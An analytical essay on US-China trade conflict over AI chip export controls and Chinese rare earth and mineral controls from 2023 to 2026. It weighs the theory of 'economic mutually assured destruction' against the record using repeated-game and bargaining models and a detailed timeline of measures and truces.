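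China's loss in 2025 was far smaller. Fishman puts its 2024 exports of rare earths and magnets at $3.4 billion, or about $280 million a month. If sales were down from that level by half in April, three-quarters in May and 40 percent in June, China lost less than half a billion dollars, and higher prices outside China may have made up part of it. That is about a tenth of Nvidia's write-off alone. The loss fell mainly on magnet makers, because China's refineries could still sell to customers at home.

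On these figures, China's export controls were far more cost-effective, since they stopped car plants on three continents for a fraction of what the H20 restriction cost Nvidia. But the figures cover only the first months, and China's losses may last longer. Nvidia might win back its lost customers if it gets a licence, but China's magnet makers may never recover a foreign carmaker that signs a long contract with a new refinery or designs a motor without dysprosium.

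## How fear of retaliation restrains both sides

When a government cuts off a rival's supplies, its own firms lose sales and the rival may cut off something in return. China earns only a few billion dollars a year from exports of rare earths and magnets, so retaliation would hurt it much more than the lost sales. The United States gives up more in sales than China does, but it is also vulnerable to retaliation because its car plants and weapons makers need Chinese magnets.

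### Economic mutually assured destruction

Natalucci and Rebucci argue that this fear of retaliation now restrains both governments and prevents a deeper split between the two economies. They call this "economic mutually assured destruction", after the nuclear doctrine that neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in reply, though the threat here is economic disruption.

The two sides can deter each other without equal weapons, as long as the weaker one can inflict losses that outweigh what the stronger would gain. Natalucci and Rebucci concede that rare earths give China no direct hold on the firms at the core of America's technological lead. They still call China's refining a "second-strike capability", the nuclear term for forces that survive an attack and can answer it. They argue that restraint comes about because "each discovers that the other can inflict comparable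 pain", not because of goodwill on either side. They liken the truce to leaving warheads on alert while agreeing not to launch.

They set three predictions against the older view that only the United States has leverage.

| | If only the United States has leverage | If each side can hurt the other |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Washington escalates alone, and China gives way or makes lopsided concessions | Both escalate, and each shows that it can retaliate on a comparable scale |
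| Retaliation and its aftermath | China's countermeasures are symbolic | Both stand down but keep their controls ready for use |
| What companies tell investors | Only American restrictions matter | Chinese restrictions matter too, mainly in chips and minerals |

Natalucci and Rebucci find that events since 2025 fit the right-hand column on all three counts. That is good evidence that China can hit back, but weaker evidence that fear of retaliation restrains either side. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody launches, whereas the first prediction counts launches by both sides as support for the theory. The events of 2025 look more like two governments testing how much a cutoff hurts and stopping once they knew. Financial markets can also restrain Washington without pressure from Chinese mineral controls. In April 2025 Trump paused his new tariffs on every country except China after American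 shares, bonds and the dollar had all fallen.

They compare the standoff to Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the passage out of the Persian Gulf that carries about 20 percent of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran closed the strait within days. Fishman describes how easily it did so. Iran struck a few ships with drones and missiles, and the owners of other tankers kept them away, while Iranian oil still passed through. Analysts had assumed that Iran would have to lay scores of mines and would block its own oil exports in the process. Energy prices soared, and Washington changed its war aims and lifted sanctions on some 140 million barrels of Iranian oil.

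The comparison with Iran holds to the extent that a much weaker state can do enough damage to change a stronger one's plans. But Iran's hold on the strait did not deter the attack. Fishman thinks American officials had probably misjudged what Iran could do, and an underrated weapon does not deter an opponent until it has been used. The United States may have underrated China's refining monopoly in the same way before April 2025, but it no longer does. Iran was also at war when it closed the strait, while China would be risking a large peacetime trade.

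Some commentators in China's state media make much the same case as Natalucci and Rebucci. Sun (2025), a political scientist at an American university, wrote in *Interdependence and Strategic Symmetry*, a piece for the state broadcaster CGTN, that "mutual dependence can restrain conflict as effectively as it provokes it". Sun thinks that tariffs, chip bans and rare earth controls begin as tests of the other side's resolve and become accepted boundaries once each government has learned what the other will tolerate. The truce came eleven days after the piece appeared, in line with its forecast of restraint. Sun also expects the calm to survive if both countries become self-sufficient, because great powers have always had other ties, such as royal marriages. But Britain, Germany and Russia went to war in 1914 even though their monarchs were cousins.

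### What deterrence requires

Fear of retaliation restrains both governments only if each can hurt the other, believes the other would retaliate, expects the other to match its restraint, and can see what the other has done.

The capacity to hurt is the best supported of these, though people disagree about how evenly the two sides share it. The economist Adam Posen argued in *Foreign Affairs* in April 2025 that China has "escalation dominance", meaning that Beijing can answer any economic weapon Washington picks with a stronger one. If he is right, only the United States has reason to hold back. Fishman thinks this underrates the American position and cites ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. In 2018 Washington cut ZTE off from Qualcomm's chips and other inputs, and within weeks the company announced that its main operations had ceased. It survived because Xi Jinping personally asked Trump for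 a reprieve. ZTE was one firm, and China has had years since then to stockpile and to develop its own chips. But Posen's view also fits poorly with Beijing's decision in November 2026 to keep its own controls suspended after Washington had tightened the chip rules, since a government that could win any exchange would have had little reason to wait.

It is less clear whether each side believes the other's threats. China made its threats credible in October 2025, when MOFCOM responded to the Affiliates Rule within ten days with its widest controls yet. American threats are less credible. Fishman says that the White House under Trump "recoils as soon as markets dip", and that the world has learned this. Beijing can probably believe threats of measures whose cost would fall on a few rich firms such as Nvidia, but it has less reason to believe threats of measures that would raise prices for American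 voters.

China's latest threat is hard to interpret. On 17 November 2026, after the new rule on rented chips, MOFCOM promised countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States. The threat may have been empty, but The Straits Times interprets the extension as patience, with Beijing waiting to see how Washington enforces the rule. The length of the extension supports that interpretation, since the first suspension ran for a year and this one runs for two months, to 27 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports an equally short pause, to 10 January, for the controls of October 2025. Beijing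 could therefore retaliate in January by letting either suspension lapse. The Straits Times also suggests a motive that has little to do with chips, that Xi wants stable relations with Washington before a leadership congress in 2027.

The weakest part of the argument is the expectation that each side will return the other's restraint. China extended its rare earth suspension on 9 November, and the new American chip rule followed a week later. MOFCOM complained that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. Chinese officials could fairly conclude that holding back on minerals does not lead the United States to hold back on chips.

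The two governments don't always want the same thing from a control. Fishman distinguishes measures that aim to change a government's behaviour from those that aim to weaken it. Threatening the first kind works because the target can avoid the harm by complying. Chip controls have mostly been the second kind. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, described their aim as keeping "as large of a lead as possible", which no Chinese concession would satisfy. Trump's officials are divided. Some, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, want tighter controls, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has talked of getting China "addicted" to American chips, which would build leverage for later. BIS, part of Lutnick's department, issued the November rule, but according to its press release (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Beijing therefore has to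 guess both what American officials intend and which of them will prevail.

Each government can read the other's published rules, but licensing is much harder to observe. Reuters Breakingviews columnist Robyn Mak noted in The Sun Malaysia that Chinese rare earth shipments to the United States rose 660 percent in one month in mid-2025, although Beijing had not changed its export rules. Shipments could also fall without a rule change, and slow licensing would not violate the terms of a truce. American moves are probably easier to see because, even when BIS acts through private letters, American companies have to tell investors about large losses, as Nvidia did over the H20.

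### How cutoffs differ from missiles

The nuclear comparison is imperfect because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out, the United States and the Soviet Union began the Cold War with separate economies, so neither could do the other much harm by withholding supplies. Carnegie calls the present danger "mutually assured disruption". The economist Barry Eichengreen takes the nuclear parallel more seriously. His *How dominant states shape trade patterns to advantage* (2026) warns that a miscalculation would be devastating and that the retaliation of 2025 "could easily have spiralled out of control". Such escalation was possible, but several features of supply cutoffs make catastrophe less likely than with missiles, and small attacks much more likely.

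A supply cutoff can be of any size. For example, Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that China still bars exports to American military users while its wider ban on gallium, germanium and antimony is suspended. Partial restrictions let both governments respond in proportion, but they also make it less clear which actions the other side must avoid. In the nuclear case, that threshold is fairly clear.

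Unlike a nuclear strike, a cutoff can also be reversed, at least for a while. Washington lifted its H20 ban within months, and Mak describes the reversal as a trade for continued supplies of Chinese rare earths. Because mistakes do less damage, officials can try a cutoff, see what happens, and later lift it in exchange for concessions.

It is often hard to tell who is responsible for a disruption, because a government can deny having ordered a delay and companies may be more cautious than the rules require. When Nvidia's sellers refuse cloud firms that the November rule would allow them to supply, the Chinese customers lose their chips and blame Washington for a decision it did not make.

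Nuclear retaliation threatens the leaders who would order an attack, but a magnet shortage first hurts firms such as carmakers, which then have to persuade the White House to change its policy on Nvidia's chips. That pressure worked in 2025 because a closed Ford plant is very visible. A shortage that raised costs slightly for hundreds of small manufacturers might do as much total damage but create far less pressure.

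Finally, a cutoff weakens the supplier's leverage, because buyers look for other suppliers and a near-monopolist loses power quickly once they find some. Russia, for example, developed its own payment system after 2014. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) suggest that this helps to explain why the sweeping sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. They also used language models to read companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms had responded to American chip controls by spending more on research at home.

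This gives a government a reason for restraint apart from fear of retaliation, because a chokepoint stays effective if it is not used. Clayton and colleagues go further and argue that a dominant power can gain by binding itself to limits, because customers who feel safe won't pay for alternatives. They see institutions such as the World Trade Organization partly as commitments of this kind. But customers have to believe the commitment, and Fishman notes that every American president this century has imposed sanctions at about twice the rate of his predecessor.

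### Restraint as a repeated game

The two governments face the same choice every year, and economists study such situations as repeated games. Suppose that a cutoff brings a one-time gain *g*, after subtracting the supplier's own lost sales. The other side retaliates, and from then on the first side loses *l* every year compared with what it would have had under mutual restraint. A government values next year less than this one, so it multiplies next year's loss by *d*, a number between 0 and 1, the following year's by *d*², and so on. The losses add up to *l* × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), which equals *l* × *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint holds if

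*g* ≤ *l* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

With *g* = 4, *l* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, the right side is 9, so a cutoff leaves the government worse off even though its gain is four times the yearly loss. At *d* = 0.8 the right side is 4, equal to the gain, and at any lower *d* the government does better with a cutoff.

Impatience lowers *d*, but so does doubt that trade will continue. Suppose a government would have a *d* of 0.95 if trade were sure to continue, but it sees a one-in-five chance that the relationship will collapse next year whatever it does. Its effective *d* is then 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, which is too low to sustain restraint, so the expectation of a break can be enough to cause one.

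Mistakes have a similar effect. If there is a chance *q* each year that one side mistakes slow licensing for a deliberate cutoff and retaliates, restraint is worth less because it may not last anyway. In the formula, *d* becomes *d* × (1 − *q*). If *d* is 0.9, the adjusted value falls below 0.8 once *q* exceeds one in nine.

The formula also assumes that the punishment lasts forever, but the exchanges of 2025 ended within months. If the punishment lasts one year, the loss is only *l* × *d*, or 0.9 in the example, and *l* must exceed 4.4 to deter a gain of 4. Short punishments must therefore be severe, and a minerals cutoff suits this well because buyers feel the loss within weeks. The harm from a chip cutoff builds up over years, so the American threat depends much more on Beijing's belief that Washington would sustain the cutoff. Finally, the formula assumes that *l* never changes, which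 will not be true if buyers build their own refineries and chip plants.

### When containing a rival pays

In the repeated game, the gain *g* is given. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) offers a theory of where it comes from. In its model, two great powers each produce an input, such as chips, and a finished product, such as AI services, that needs both powers' inputs. Some other countries, called boundary countries, buy finished products from both powers. The powers first decide how heavily to tax or restrict the inputs they sell to each other. Each then threatens to withhold its finished product from the boundary countries unless they pay or change what they buy. Production and trade come last.

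A boundary country will give Washington no more than it would lose by doing without the American product, which is not much if a good Chinese product is available. Washington can therefore increase its power over such countries by withholding the chips that the Chinese product depends on, which makes that product worse or more expensive. The United States then loses the profit on those chips.

A stripped-down version of the model, with fixed prices and no economies of scale, shows how much depends on similarity. Let *a* be what the first unit of the American product is worth to the country after paying for it, and *b* the same for the Chinese product. Let *K* measure how far one can replace the other, from 0 for unrelated products to nearly 1 for almost identical ones. As long as the country would use both, its loss from an American cutoff is

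(*a* − *Kb*)² ÷ 2(1 − *K*²)

Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 10, and that chip restrictions would reduce *b* to 8.

| *K* | American power before chip restrictions | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 24 | 7.3 |
| 0.8 | 5.6 | 18 | 12.4 |

If the products are unrelated, restricting chips adds nothing to American power, and Washington does better to sell them at a good markup, which Clayton and colleagues call accommodation. If the products are close substitutes, restricting chips more than triples American power, and containment is likely to be worth the lost sales.

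Natalucci and Rebucci mention the unexpected advances of Chinese open-source models, most recently from the developer Moonshot. Under this economic model, as Chinese and American AI products converge, Washington loses power over third countries but gains more from chip restrictions. The pressure to contain China should therefore grow as Chinese AI improves, even if Beijing does nothing hostile. But Washington also gains more from containment when the American product is more attractive, so if Chinese products pulled clearly ahead, it would have less power over third countries to protect and more reason to take the revenue from chip sales. It also matters whether customers in Brazil or Indonesia would switch, which depends on price and trust as well as quality.

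The main model leaves out deterrence, because each power sets its restrictions once and cannot respond to the other's. In an extension, the two bargain first and threaten each other with what they will do if the talks fail. With equal bargaining power, the side that would lose more from failure transfers half the difference to the other, in money or concessions. If China would lose 60 and the United States 40, China transfers 10 and both drop their threats. Clayton and colleagues think this fits the way Washington has used chips and Beijing has used rare earths. The extension also shows why neither government stops building substitutes during a truce. If making its own chips reduced China's loss from 60 to 40, China would transfer nothing.

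### Small cutoffs under a large truce

One objection is that if fear prevents a total cutoff, smaller cutoffs become safer to impose. The American strategist Glenn Snyder made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1965. He argued that if both sides are sure that neither will start an all-out war, they can fight limited wars with more confidence.

*US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June 2026 China put ten American firms on its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement. The American rule on rented chips followed in November. Neither government treated the other's move as the end of the truce, and the repeated game may explain why. Suppose a country gains 0.5 from a small cutoff. Losing 9 from a permanent break would be more than enough to deter it, but nobody would believe that threat, because a permanent break hurts the punisher too. A believable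 reprisal is small and brief. If the country loses only 0.3 from it a year later, the small cutoff still leaves it better off.

Natalucci and Rebucci accept much of this. They expect the contest to move into technical standards, subsidies, competition for talent and pressure on third countries. Small cutoffs also weaken the large threat that is supposed to keep the peace. Fishman warns against tightening controls step by step, because the target starts finding other suppliers and workarounds after the first step, so each later step achieves less.

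Third countries get little protection from the balance. In *The Great Game*, boundary countries often benefit when the two powers contain each other, because each power offers them an alternative to the other. They may be worse off when the powers accommodate each other. *Tech War 2.0* (2025), from the European Union's security think tank EUISS, argues that China has learned it can disrupt European industry with little harm to itself. The brief also warns that American restrictions could fall unevenly on European technology exports to China. It urges the EU to activate its anti-coercion instrument, a law that lets the bloc answer economic pressure with trade restrictions.

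## What the United States and China did between 2023 and 2026

The contest over chips and minerals began on 7 October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Beijing at first responded with protests and a complaint to the World Trade Organization, and in May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American memory chip maker. It announced its first mineral control in July 2023, and from then until late 2025 it answered most major American measures, and two Dutch ones, with a control of its own.

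| Trigger | China's reply | Days between | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch limits on chip-making machines, 30 June 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | 3 | Still in force |
| Wider American chip rule, 17 October 2023 | Licences for graphite | 3 | Still in force |
| American chip package, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States | 1 | China suspended the ban in November 2025 |
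| American tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Equal tariff, licences for seven rare earths | 2 | Both cut tariffs in May 2025, licences still in force |
| Affiliates Rule, 29 September 2025 | Six announcements on rare earths and other goods | 10 | Both suspended their measures in November 2025 |
| Dutch order over Nexperia, 30 September 2025 | Ban on exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant | 4 | China granted exemptions in November 2025 |
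| American rule on rented chips, 16 November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures | 1 | No countermeasure by early December |

### Mineral licences and the first ban

After months of American lobbying, the Dutch government announced on 30 June 2023 that ASML would need export licences for more of its advanced machines. Three days later MOFCOM said that exports of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that month, and shipments restarted in the autumn as MOFCOM approved applications.

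In October 2023 the United States continued to tighten its export controls with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which covered chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2022 limits. Within three days, China imposed export licensing on graphite, which battery makers use for anodes.

In December 2024 BIS enlarged the Entity List and restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. A day later, China banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as industrial diamonds. The Chinese notice, reprinted in 广西新闻网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026), also prohibits anyone in any country from passing the Chinese goods on to American buyers. MOFCOM thus claimed authority over trade outside China ten months before its October 2025 package. The claim had little effect at first, since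 antimony kept arriving through Thailand and Mexico.

Six weeks after the ban, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. By January 2025 China had restricted four minerals, and American controls were broader than when it began restricting them.

### Tariffs and magnets

In February 2025 Donald Trump's second administration put a 10 percent tariff on all Chinese goods, and on the same day China began to require export licences for tungsten and four other metals. The American tariff doubled in March. On 2 April Trump added another 34 points, bringing it to 54 percent. Two days later China matched the 34 percent and began to require export licences for seven rare earths. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China also barred sales of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses,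 to 16 American entities that month. By 12 April the American tariff was 145 percent and China's new tariff was 125 percent.

Tariffs that high stop most trade, and both governments wanted to bring them down. In Geneva on 11 May they agreed to cut the April tariffs to 10 percent for 90 days. Two days later, BIS warned companies around the world that using Huawei's AI chips could violate American export controls. In their Asia Society analysis, *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade*, Kelly and Hirson call this the first flare-up of the truce and say Beijing responded by tightening rare earth licensing. Magnet exports, which were already falling, fell further that month.

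Washington then cut off chip design software, aircraft parts and ethane, a gas that Chinese plants turn into plastics. China buys nearly all its imported ethane from the United States, which seemed to give Washington strong leverage. But China also takes about half of America's ethane exports, and the sellers had no other customer of that size.

In London on 9 and 10 June, each side agreed to ease its cutoffs in exchange for relief from the other's. The United States had lifted its new restrictions by early July, and Chinese magnet exports recovered over the summer. After talks in Stockholm on 28 and 29 July, the two sides extended the tariff truce to 10 November. In August Washington let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Beijing gave up less, and Natalucci and Rebucci note that its April licence requirement stayed in force and that American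 manufacturers still had trouble getting supplies.

### Ten days in the autumn

BIS had been working on the Affiliates Rule for some time before publishing it on 29 September 2025, two weeks after another round of trade talks in Madrid. On 9 October MOFCOM responded with six coordinated announcements, its widest export controls so far. MOFCOM had probably prepared much of the package earlier and waited for an occasion to release it, because ten days is a short time to write six sets of rules that include a threshold for Chinese content in foreign goods.

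On 10 October Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. The S&P 500 index of American shares fell 2.7 percent that day, and he softened his tone over the weekend.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch chip company, was caught between the two governments in the same weeks. It makes simple parts such as diodes and transistors, many of which cost a few cents, and sells them to nearly every carmaker. It produces much of its silicon in Europe but sends about 70 percent of it to Dongguan in southern China for packaging. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS had put on the Entity List in December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule extended the American restrictions to Nexperia.

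On 30 September, a day after BIS published the rule, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over Nexperia's decisions, saying it feared the Chinese owner was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive a week later. Dutch ministers denied that the United States had pressured them, but court papers showed that American officials had told them in June that the chief executive would probably have to leave if Nexperia was to be exempt.

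MOFCOM barred Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting on 4 October. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico at the end of the month and cut production in the United States and Canada, and Volkswagen warned that its own production lines were at risk.

Nobody had identified transistors like Nexperia's as a chokepoint. Other firms make them, but a carmaker has to test and approve each replacement part, which can take months. According to Natalucci and Rebucci, the wider weakness is that China packages and tests much of the world's chips. This work is less demanding than making chips but hard to move elsewhere quickly, so it gives Beijing a second way, besides minerals, to put pressure on the chip industry.

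The governments settled their part of the dispute quickly. After the Busan summit, MOFCOM exempted civilian shipments, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order. But the company's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending silicon to Dongguan in late October, and its Dutch and Chinese sides were still in dispute after the order was suspended.

### The Busan truce and the chips that followed

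Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and cut one of its tariffs on China from 20 to 10 percent. China suspended the October package on 7 November and, two days later, its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States. It also promised to buy American farm goods, including 25 million tonnes of soybeans. Washington dropped a plan to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the hacking of American telecoms companies.

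Suspending a ban did not always restore free trade. Xinhua reports that exporters still have to apply to MOFCOM for each sale to the American entities that China had listed in April.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. Kelly and Hirson had judged a major agreement on advanced chips unlikely, partly because they thought Trump had accepted that the United States must protect its lead in computing power. BIS put the decision into a rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, that caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. Exporters must also show that the sales will not take factory capacity away from American customers.

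### The summits of 2026

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, and Natalucci and Rebucci describe the meeting as one between peers. Within weeks, each government acted against the other's companies. On 31 May BIS issued guidance that Chinese-owned firms outside China still need a licence for advanced chips. *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, an alert from the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that this requirement dated from November 2023 and that BIS's 2025 decision not to enforce some newer rules did not affect it. About three weeks after the guidance, China listed ten American firms, though it may have been responding to something else.

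By the time Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had agreed to extend the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. Bessent wanted "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent said China was buying the soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) lists the results, including a deal for American coal and an agreement to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods.

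AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026) reports that on 6 November Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told He that China must immediately deliver the rare earths it had promised. Three days later both governments put the extension into effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the Affiliates Rule on hold, and MOFCOM did the same with its October 2025 package. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) lists the rare earths in that package as holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium. Dysprosium and terbium remain under the April 2025 licences.

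### November 2026

A week later BIS issued its rule on rented chips. Jensen Huang had just resigned as head of Nvidia after reports of a relationship with a woman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Republican Party had lost the midterm elections on 3 November, and The Straits Times reports that both events strengthened officials who wanted tighter controls. Lawyers at Wiley described the rule as "long-awaited", however, so neither event can fully explain it.

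China threatened countermeasures the next day but also asked for talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). Trump and Xi met that week in Shenzhen. According to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026), the summit produced nothing new on tariffs, rare earths or technology. Trump then lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back, and the company did so on 23 November.

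On 24 November MOFCOM extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales. The extension runs from 28 November to 27 January, according to the MOFCOM dates in Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The Straits Times writes that it brings the suspension into line with the rest of the truce, which would mean an end date of 10 January. Shortly after the extension, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

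Analysts explained the restraint in different ways. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that American agencies have "different practices" and that Beijing was waiting for Washington to decide what it wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China was treating the chip dispute separately from the truce, and that it had kept a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American measure went further. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Beijing had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but may have announced it early as a message to Trump.

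Neither government had announced another restriction by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again that month at a G20 summit in Florida. Greer expects to finish an investigation into Chinese industrial overcapacity by the end of the year. It could lead to new tariffs, though officials have said total tariffs will stay within the agreed level.

| Date in 2027 | What happens unless a government acts |
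|---|---|
| 10 January | The tariff truce ends, the Affiliates Rule returns, and so do China's October 2025 controls and its bans on 16 American entities |
| 19 January | Public comment on the American rule on rented chips closes |
| 27 January | China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States returns |
| 17 February | Data centres already serving large Chinese customers need a licence or face restrictions |

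Beijing has to decide on both of its suspensions before it knows how strictly BIS will enforce the rule on rented chips against existing data centres. It could retaliate too early, against a rule that BIS then enforces loosely, or give up its easiest means of retaliation before the real harm begins. Another short extension would avoid both mistakes.

### Testing the predictions of economic MAD

Natalucci and Rebucci's first prediction is that both sides escalate and each shows it can retaliate on a comparable scale. The events of 2025 fit this prediction, but those of 2023 and 2024 do not. In those earlier years China already had its refining monopoly and retaliated within days, yet Washington kept tightening its controls. China's retaliation did more damage from April 2025, because its magnet licensing closed car plants, whereas its gallium licensing had only inconvenienced a few chip makers.

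The events of November 2026 are harder to reconcile with economic MAD. The United States tightened its controls, and China threatened to respond but did not act for at least two and a half weeks. We would expect this if the older view were right and only Washington had leverage. A defender of economic MAD can answer that both sides were holding back, since BIS left the Affiliates Rule suspended and Beijing kept exporting minerals. But then both retaliation and its absence would count as support for the theory. To be testable, the theory would need a threshold for how large an American measure must be before China responds.

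The prediction that both sides would suspend their controls but keep them ready for use fits the record better. The United States has not repealed the Affiliates Rule, and China has not repealed its October package or its 2024 ban. But the United States has made two changes that were not suspensions. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document that restricted rented chips, as Morrison Foerster explains, and it changed its policy on the H200 outright. China has made no comparable permanent change.

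For their third test, Natalucci and Rebucci counted mentions of export restrictions in earnings calls around the world, in which company managers discuss results with investors. They then calculated the shares that concerned American technology controls and Chinese rare earth controls. American controls dominated from 2019 to late 2024. Chinese controls then began to appear, and by the end of 2025 the American share was still larger, but by less than ten percentage points.

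This is good evidence that Chinese controls now matter to companies outside China, and the date fits the rest of the record. But the test was easy to pass, because the rival theory predicts no measurable Chinese signal and almost any signal refutes it. Mentions also do not measure harm. An Australian mining company may bring up Chinese controls because they raise the value of its ore. And the count covers companies, not the governments that the claim is about. Mentions during 2026 would be more informative. If managers kept discussing Chinese controls after Beijing had suspended them, that would show that companies still took the threat seriously.

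### Did Washington yield?

Kelly and Hirson write that China "forced Trump to the negotiating table" by withholding rare earths and magnets. The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, wrote after Busan that the rare earth restrictions had forced Washington to delay a major expansion of its export controls. The concessions each side made partly support this reading. Between May 2025 and January 2026 the United States eased its controls on chip design software, allowed sales of the H20 and then the more powerful H200, suspended the Affiliates Rule and dropped its planned sanctions. China suspended its two broadest measures and bought soybeans, but it kept the April licences that had caused the harm. A year later American officials were still demanding the rare earths they thought their concessions had already secured.

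Part of that tally is misleading. Washington imposed the software restrictions in May 2025 as retaliation, so lifting them only restored the earlier position. Some officials had their own reasons for wanting to sell chips to China, including the revenue and the hope of keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from American companies and allies. The Affiliates Rule is the clearest case of Washington yielding, and it got something of similar size in return. The evidence suggests that China came out somewhat ahead in 2025, but not that it could dictate terms. If it could, the rule of November 2026 would be hard to explain.

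### The leaders' calendars

Domestic politics may have restrained both governments. Kelly and Hirson expected Trump to avoid new tariffs and tougher measures before the midterm elections because of inflation. They expected Xi to want calm before the Communist Party's leadership congress in 2027, with the Chinese economy weak. The timing fits this explanation well, since the Busan truce ran until a week after the American elections and BIS issued its most important chip rule of the year 13 days after them. Xi still has his congress ahead of him, and Beijing was the side that held back in November.

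The political calendar explains much less about 2025. Both leaders escalated in April and October of that year even though they could see the same dates coming. The truce came twelve months before the midterms, soon after American factories had run out of magnets. After the election, Trump lobbied for Huang, a leading advocate of selling chips to China, which also counts against a simple version of this explanation. Politics probably affects how long each leader is willing to wait, while the threat of shortages explains why they had to make a truce.

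### Buying time

A third possibility is that both governments see the truce as a chance to reduce their own weaknesses. Kelly and Hirson say that both have reasons to buy time, and point to what each did in the weeks around Busan. Washington announced a series of deals with mining firms and allies, and Bessent promised to end dependence on Chinese rare earths within 18 to 24 months. Beijing previewed a five-year plan built around control of key technologies.

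This is compatible with deterrence. A government can fear a cutoff today and use the quiet to become less vulnerable to one later. The two explanations differ on which settlements the governments would accept. If fear alone is keeping the peace, both should welcome a lasting settlement that removes the danger. If they are buying time, each will refuse any settlement that limits its own new refineries or chip plants. So far neither has had such a settlement to accept or refuse. Kelly and Hirson thought an ambitious agreement was the least likely outcome for 2026, and the year's summits did not produce one.

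### Evidence that would separate the readings

Events in January offer a partial test. If Washington softened its treatment of rented chips shortly before Beijing renewed its suspensions, that would support the view that China has more leverage. A renewal without any American concession would be consistent with deterrence, but equally consistent with Xi's political calendar or a wish for more time.

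Bessent's 18 to 24 months, counted from October 2025, end between April and October 2027, close to the congress in Beijing. If the truce collapsed late that year, it would be hard to say whether the cause was new American supply or the end of Xi's need for calm. Which side moved first would be a better clue than the timing. The United States would have less reason to keep the Affiliates Rule suspended if it had its own magnets, while Xi, if secure in a fourth term, would be freer to retaliate for American measures he had previously tolerated.

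The most direct evidence of deterrence is a measure that officials prepared and then dropped because they feared retaliation. The planned sanctions over the telecoms hacking may be one example. Megaspeed may be another, since Trump suggested that his Commerce Secretary held back on it to avoid a row with China. Neither case shows that officials were thinking specifically of rare earths. Evidence on the Chinese side is even scarcer because MOFCOM does not publish the drafts it abandons. Researchers may eventually learn more from officials' memoirs and congressional investigations than from another round of extensions.

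### What suspension does to incentives

A suspended rule returns by default when the suspension expires, whereas a government that wants to restore a repealed rule has to write a new one and take the blame for it. AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026), a reprint from The Conversation, described the original deadline as an automatic snapback of Chinese controls. Such a truce lasts only while both governments keep agreeing to extend it, and an unrelated dispute or a failure to agree in time can end it.

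Short extensions make this worse. If each renewal has a 5 percent chance of failing, a truce renewed once a year has a 5 percent chance of failing that year, while one renewed every two months has six chances to fail and a total risk of about 26 percent. The real risk per renewal may fall as officials get used to the routine, and a short term lets a government punish a breach sooner. But the change from one-year to two-month terms gives both sides more occasions to demand concessions in return for renewing.

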